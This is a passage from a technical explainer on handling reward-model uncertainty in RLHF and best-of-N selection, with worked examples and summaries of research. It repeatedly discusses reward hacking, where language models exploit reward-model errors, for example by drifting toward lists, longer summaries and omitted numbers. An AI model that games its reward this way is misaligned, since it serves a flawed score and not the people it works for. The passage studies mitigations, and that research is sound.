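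Their solution is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour in the places she has in mind. Let $w$ be the weights that express what Alice really wants and $\tilde{w}$ the weights she wrote. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ list how much of each terrain the robot crosses on average when it follows $\tilde{w}$ in those places. Then

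$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde{w}$ to the probability of each possible $w$.

Alice had no lava in mind, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward she writes. Every lava weight explains her reward equally well, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change. This is the same ambiguity as with accuracy and length.

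Knowing about the ambiguity does not by itself make the robot careful. Suppose each step costs 1 point. The direct route takes 4 steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes 8. The robot considers three lava weights equally likely:

| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average reward will cross the lava, because averaging over the weights gives the same plan as using the average weight and ignoring the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample plausible weights and choose the path with the best worst-case reward.

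Finding the worst case requires a reference point, since adding a constant to all the rewards under one set of weights can change which case is worst. Of the three reference points tested, the best was to count the average experience in Alice's original environment as zero under every set of weights. Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped. A single set of weights then has to assign low reward to only one kind of terrain, whereas the worst case for a whole path may require a set that assigns low reward to several.

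In simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, this robot entered lava substantially less often than one that took the reward literally. In the hardest version, the robot had no category for lava and saw each square only as 50 numbers whose pattern depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, so the robot couldn't tell that the terrain was new.

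The experiment measured only how often the robot touched lava, and the maps contained no unfamiliar terrain that was good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

### Subtracting a penalty

For scoring replies, the usual form of caution is simpler:

$$\text{cautious score} = s - \gamma u$$

Here $s$ is the ordinary score, $u$ is its uncertainty and $\gamma$ sets how heavily the uncertainty counts.

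Suppose a reward model gives accuracy and length equal weight. Reply C then leads B by 1 point, and E, the unrated reply with accuracy 10, leads B by 3.5. After three comparisons among A, B and C, the Bayesian formula gave an uncertainty of 0.39 for C's lead and 6.51 for E's. Without a penalty, a best-of-N program chooses E. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, C's lead falls to 0.80 and E's to 0.24, so the program chooses C.

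The choice flips when $\gamma$ is about 0.41. The feedback on A, B and C gives no reason to set $\gamma$ at 0.3 rather than 0.5, so the modeller has to decide separately how careful the program should be.

### Penalising disagreement

The first experiments with language models used the disagreement in an ensemble as the uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Here are two imaginary replies, each scored by five models:

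| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply G | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Reply H | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging favours G, and both cautious rules favour H. If four of the models have overrated G in the same way, the fifth is enough to stop the cautious rules from choosing it.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on comparisons labelled by a larger one, which also scored the final replies. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 replies. The ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. With either cautious rule, the selected reply's score never declined as the number of replies grew, but with averaging it did when the labels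 were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty removed it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell noticeably.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift probability towards the lowest scores in the ensemble, but pays a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence. The reply's cautious score is then

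$$-\tau \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\tau}\right)$$

where $r_k$ is the score from model $k$. If $\tau$ is very large, this is the average, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, and exactly that if the scores follow a bell curve.

G's scores do not follow a bell curve. With $\tau$ at 0.25, subtracting the variance term gives G a score of −5, far below the lowest score any model gave it, while the full formula gives −0.6. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the distribution's shape in any detail. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

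Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. On summaries of Reddit posts, the replies chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's replies 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared their pretraining and 90% when they had different pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation seldom did better than the average alone, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. In these tests, most of the benefit came from combining several different models, and scoring more cautiously added little.

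The members of their ensembles also shared several errors. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of replies to general requests, among both the replies raters preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages they copied from the original post. Language models trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably to avoid getting them wrong. The members of each ensemble all rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

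### Penalising what a second network fails to predict

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity without using an ensemble. They start with a finished reward model and record the features it computes partway through the network for each reply. They then train a second, usually simpler network to predict those features, using ordinary replies that the language model wrote to a set of practice prompts. The second network learns to predict the features of typical replies well, but tends to do badly on unusual ones. The penalty is its squared error:

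$$u = \lVert \text{predicted features} - \text{actual features} \rVert^2$$

Training the second network requires prompts and replies but no ratings. Researchers who train game-playing agents have long used the same error as a "curiosity" bonus, to send the agents to places they have not seen. Yu and colleagues use the error as a penalty instead and call this "caution".

They tested the method on replies from a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the second network only on school mathematics from the GSM8K dataset, then also used it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). These are the percentages of correct answers when each method chose from 512 replies:

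| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three datasets. On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of replies grew. With the penalty added, it peaked at 82.6% and ended only slightly lower.

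The bottom row is more surprising. Choosing the most familiar reply while ignoring the reward model's score was almost as good as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two datasets. On BBH-Hard it was right twice as often. The reward model was evidently so poor at these tasks that using its score at all did harm. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity can compensate for a bad reward model, but it provides less evidence about what the penalty would add to a good one.

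The choice of features mattered more than the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 80% and 81% when the penalty made up 60% or 80% of the combined score, though at 20% the penalty had little effect. When the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy never rose above 75%. A more elaborate second network predicted the features more accurately, but it was worse at detecting unusual replies because it predicted their features well too.

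One of their examples shows the kind of reply the penalty marks down. Sarah does four times as much laundry as David, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, and Sarah does 400 pounds. The question is how much Raymond's and David's loads differ. Of 1,000 replies, the reward model scored highest a long, orderly explanation that mistakenly used half of David's load for Raymond's and so gave 50 pounds instead of 100. With the penalty, this reply dropped to 996th place.

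The reply also lacked a final line giving its answer in the required format, which Yu and colleagues think probably made it look unusual. If so, the penalty marked down a wrong answer because of its missing last line, and might not have marked down the same bad reasoning with the right ending. It could also mark down a correct solution because its layout was unusual.

### Keeping the whole selection close to the usual replies

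Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, don't estimate the uncertainty of each reply. They limit how much more likely the selection can make any reply than it was when the language model wrote it. The probability of choosing reply $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{s(y) - t}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is how often the language model writes $y$, and the program sets the threshold $t$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the selection more cautious.

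Suppose 999 in 1,000 replies score 3, and the remaining one, of a strange kind, scores 5. If a best-of-N program draws 10,000 replies, it will almost certainly find the strange kind and choose it. Under Huang and colleagues' rule with $\beta$ at 1, the threshold is about 2.0 and the strange kind has a 0.3% chance of being chosen, three times its original frequency. With $\beta$ at 0.01, its chance is 20%. Drawing more replies does not change these figures.

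Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, the cautious rule is optimal in their setting up to a constant factor. They also prove that its quality stays above a guaranteed level however many replies it searches, while best-of-N has no such guarantee. Their experiments chose from about 8,000 replies by the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to taking the language model's replies as they came, while the cautious rule roughly preserved it. With the two best reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant, even though they tuned $\beta$ for each comparison.

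Yu and colleagues object that this approach is too conservative because it holds back every rare reply equally, including the good ones. The example supports their objection, since the 0.3% would be the same if the strange reply were a breakthrough. But a penalty for unpredictable features cannot identify a breakthrough either, and can only avoid marking down rare replies whose features happen to look normal.

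Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of selection there are cases in which it falls short of the best replies by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on ordinary replies. If the best replies are all equally good and the language model writes one of them 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can be at least 0.125. If the best replies are four times as rare, it doubles to 0.25. So the rarer the good replies are, the more accurate the reward model has to be before any program can reliably pick them out.

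Caution at one stage of training might even make reward hacking worse at the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model on fixed comparisons, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of the damage from reward hacking was 31 for the least cautious version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. They propose that caution does this by making replies less varied, but after the first stage they measured nearly the same variety in all three versions.

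### What caution costs

Most of these tests for best-of-N use questions with one correct answer and give no extra credit for a brilliant solution. An unfamiliar reply can at best tie with a familiar correct one, so a program loses little by rejecting it. On GSM8K, typical replies also tend to be right, which is why familiarity alone could reach 80.3%. Given 512 jokes, the same method would pick the most ordinary one. Raters already have a typicality bias, so the penalty for unfamiliarity could push a program even further towards ordinary replies.

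How much caution is reasonable depends on the stakes. Suppose an unfamiliar reply scores 2 points more than the best familiar one. It may be as good as its score suggests, or it may actually be worth 4 points less than the familiar reply. On average, choosing it is better only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. If a bad reply is easy to discard, so that choosing it loses only 0.1 points, a 5% chance is enough.

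Accuracy figures do not measure how many good but unusual replies a penalty has caused a system to reject. Recommendation systems provide more direct evidence of what is lost by neglecting new options, because a platform can try showing a new video or picture before it has any record of clicks.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran an experiment on one of the largest short-video platforms. They randomly divided users and videos into two groups, so that each group of users saw only its own videos. One group had the ordinary recommendation system, and the other had a system that reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received a certain number of positive reactions, it lost its reserved place and competed like any other.

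After three months, the second group had 48% more videos with over 10,000 further positive reactions and 54% more with over 10 million. If it had done only as well as the first group, about a third of these successful videos would have been missing. Some of the increase came from creators in the second group making more videos that did well, not from the discovery of overlooked videos. Popularity is also an imperfect measure of worth. Still, the effect was large, and a short test could easily have missed it, because showing people uncertain content often reduces their engagement at first, as Su and colleagues note. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that reserving a place for new content increased positive interactions with that content by about 2.5%, with only a minor effect on short-term engagement.

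A system can also mark down new options by accident. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *PinEqualizer* that Pinterest's ranking models relied heavily on how people had reacted to an item in the past, so they underrated new items and overrated old ones. Default values also put new items at a disadvantage when they stood in for content descriptions that had not yet been computed. The engineers replaced these defaults with random values typical of other items. During training, they also hid past reactions at random, which made the models rely more on an item's content.

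These and other changes increased the number of times Pinterest showed new content by 350%. To find out whether new content was worth showing, Gudmundsson and colleagues showed one group of users only items that existed before the experiment. The other group also saw new items, while the system removed an equal amount of content at random to keep the comparison fair. The new items made results worse in the short term, but the long-term gain in users who kept coming back outweighed this.

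The results from video and picture sites are good evidence that caution can have a large hidden downside, but a bad video does far less harm than bad medical advice.

### Exploring before caution is needed

The opposite policy adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that the bonus and the penalty have the same mathematical form with opposite signs. For a bell curve, the optimistic score is the average plus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance. Pinterest's engineers also use a kind of optimism, since they stop testing a new item for lack of interest only when even a high estimate of its appeal falls below a threshold.

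Optimism makes sense while feedback is still coming in, because even a bad choice provides information. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a single training method for language models that is optimistic when it can collect new comparisons and pessimistic when the data are fixed.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) gives evidence that exploration can save raters' time. Its best method chose pairs of replies to compare by drawing each reply according to its probability of being the best. The language model reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than when pairs were chosen without regard to uncertainty. An earlier attempt by Gleave and Irving did no better than random choice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that some earlier exploration bonuses can fail to steer a language model towards uncertain replies.

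Raters can judge a strange reply without anyone acting on it, so a developer can explore unfamiliar replies while collecting feedback and still be cautious with users. In the running example, one comparison between D and B reduces the uncertainty about E's lead from 6.51 to 3.92. If the scores stayed about the same, E, which no rater had seen, would then beat C, 1.54 to 0.80, even with $\gamma$ at 0.5.
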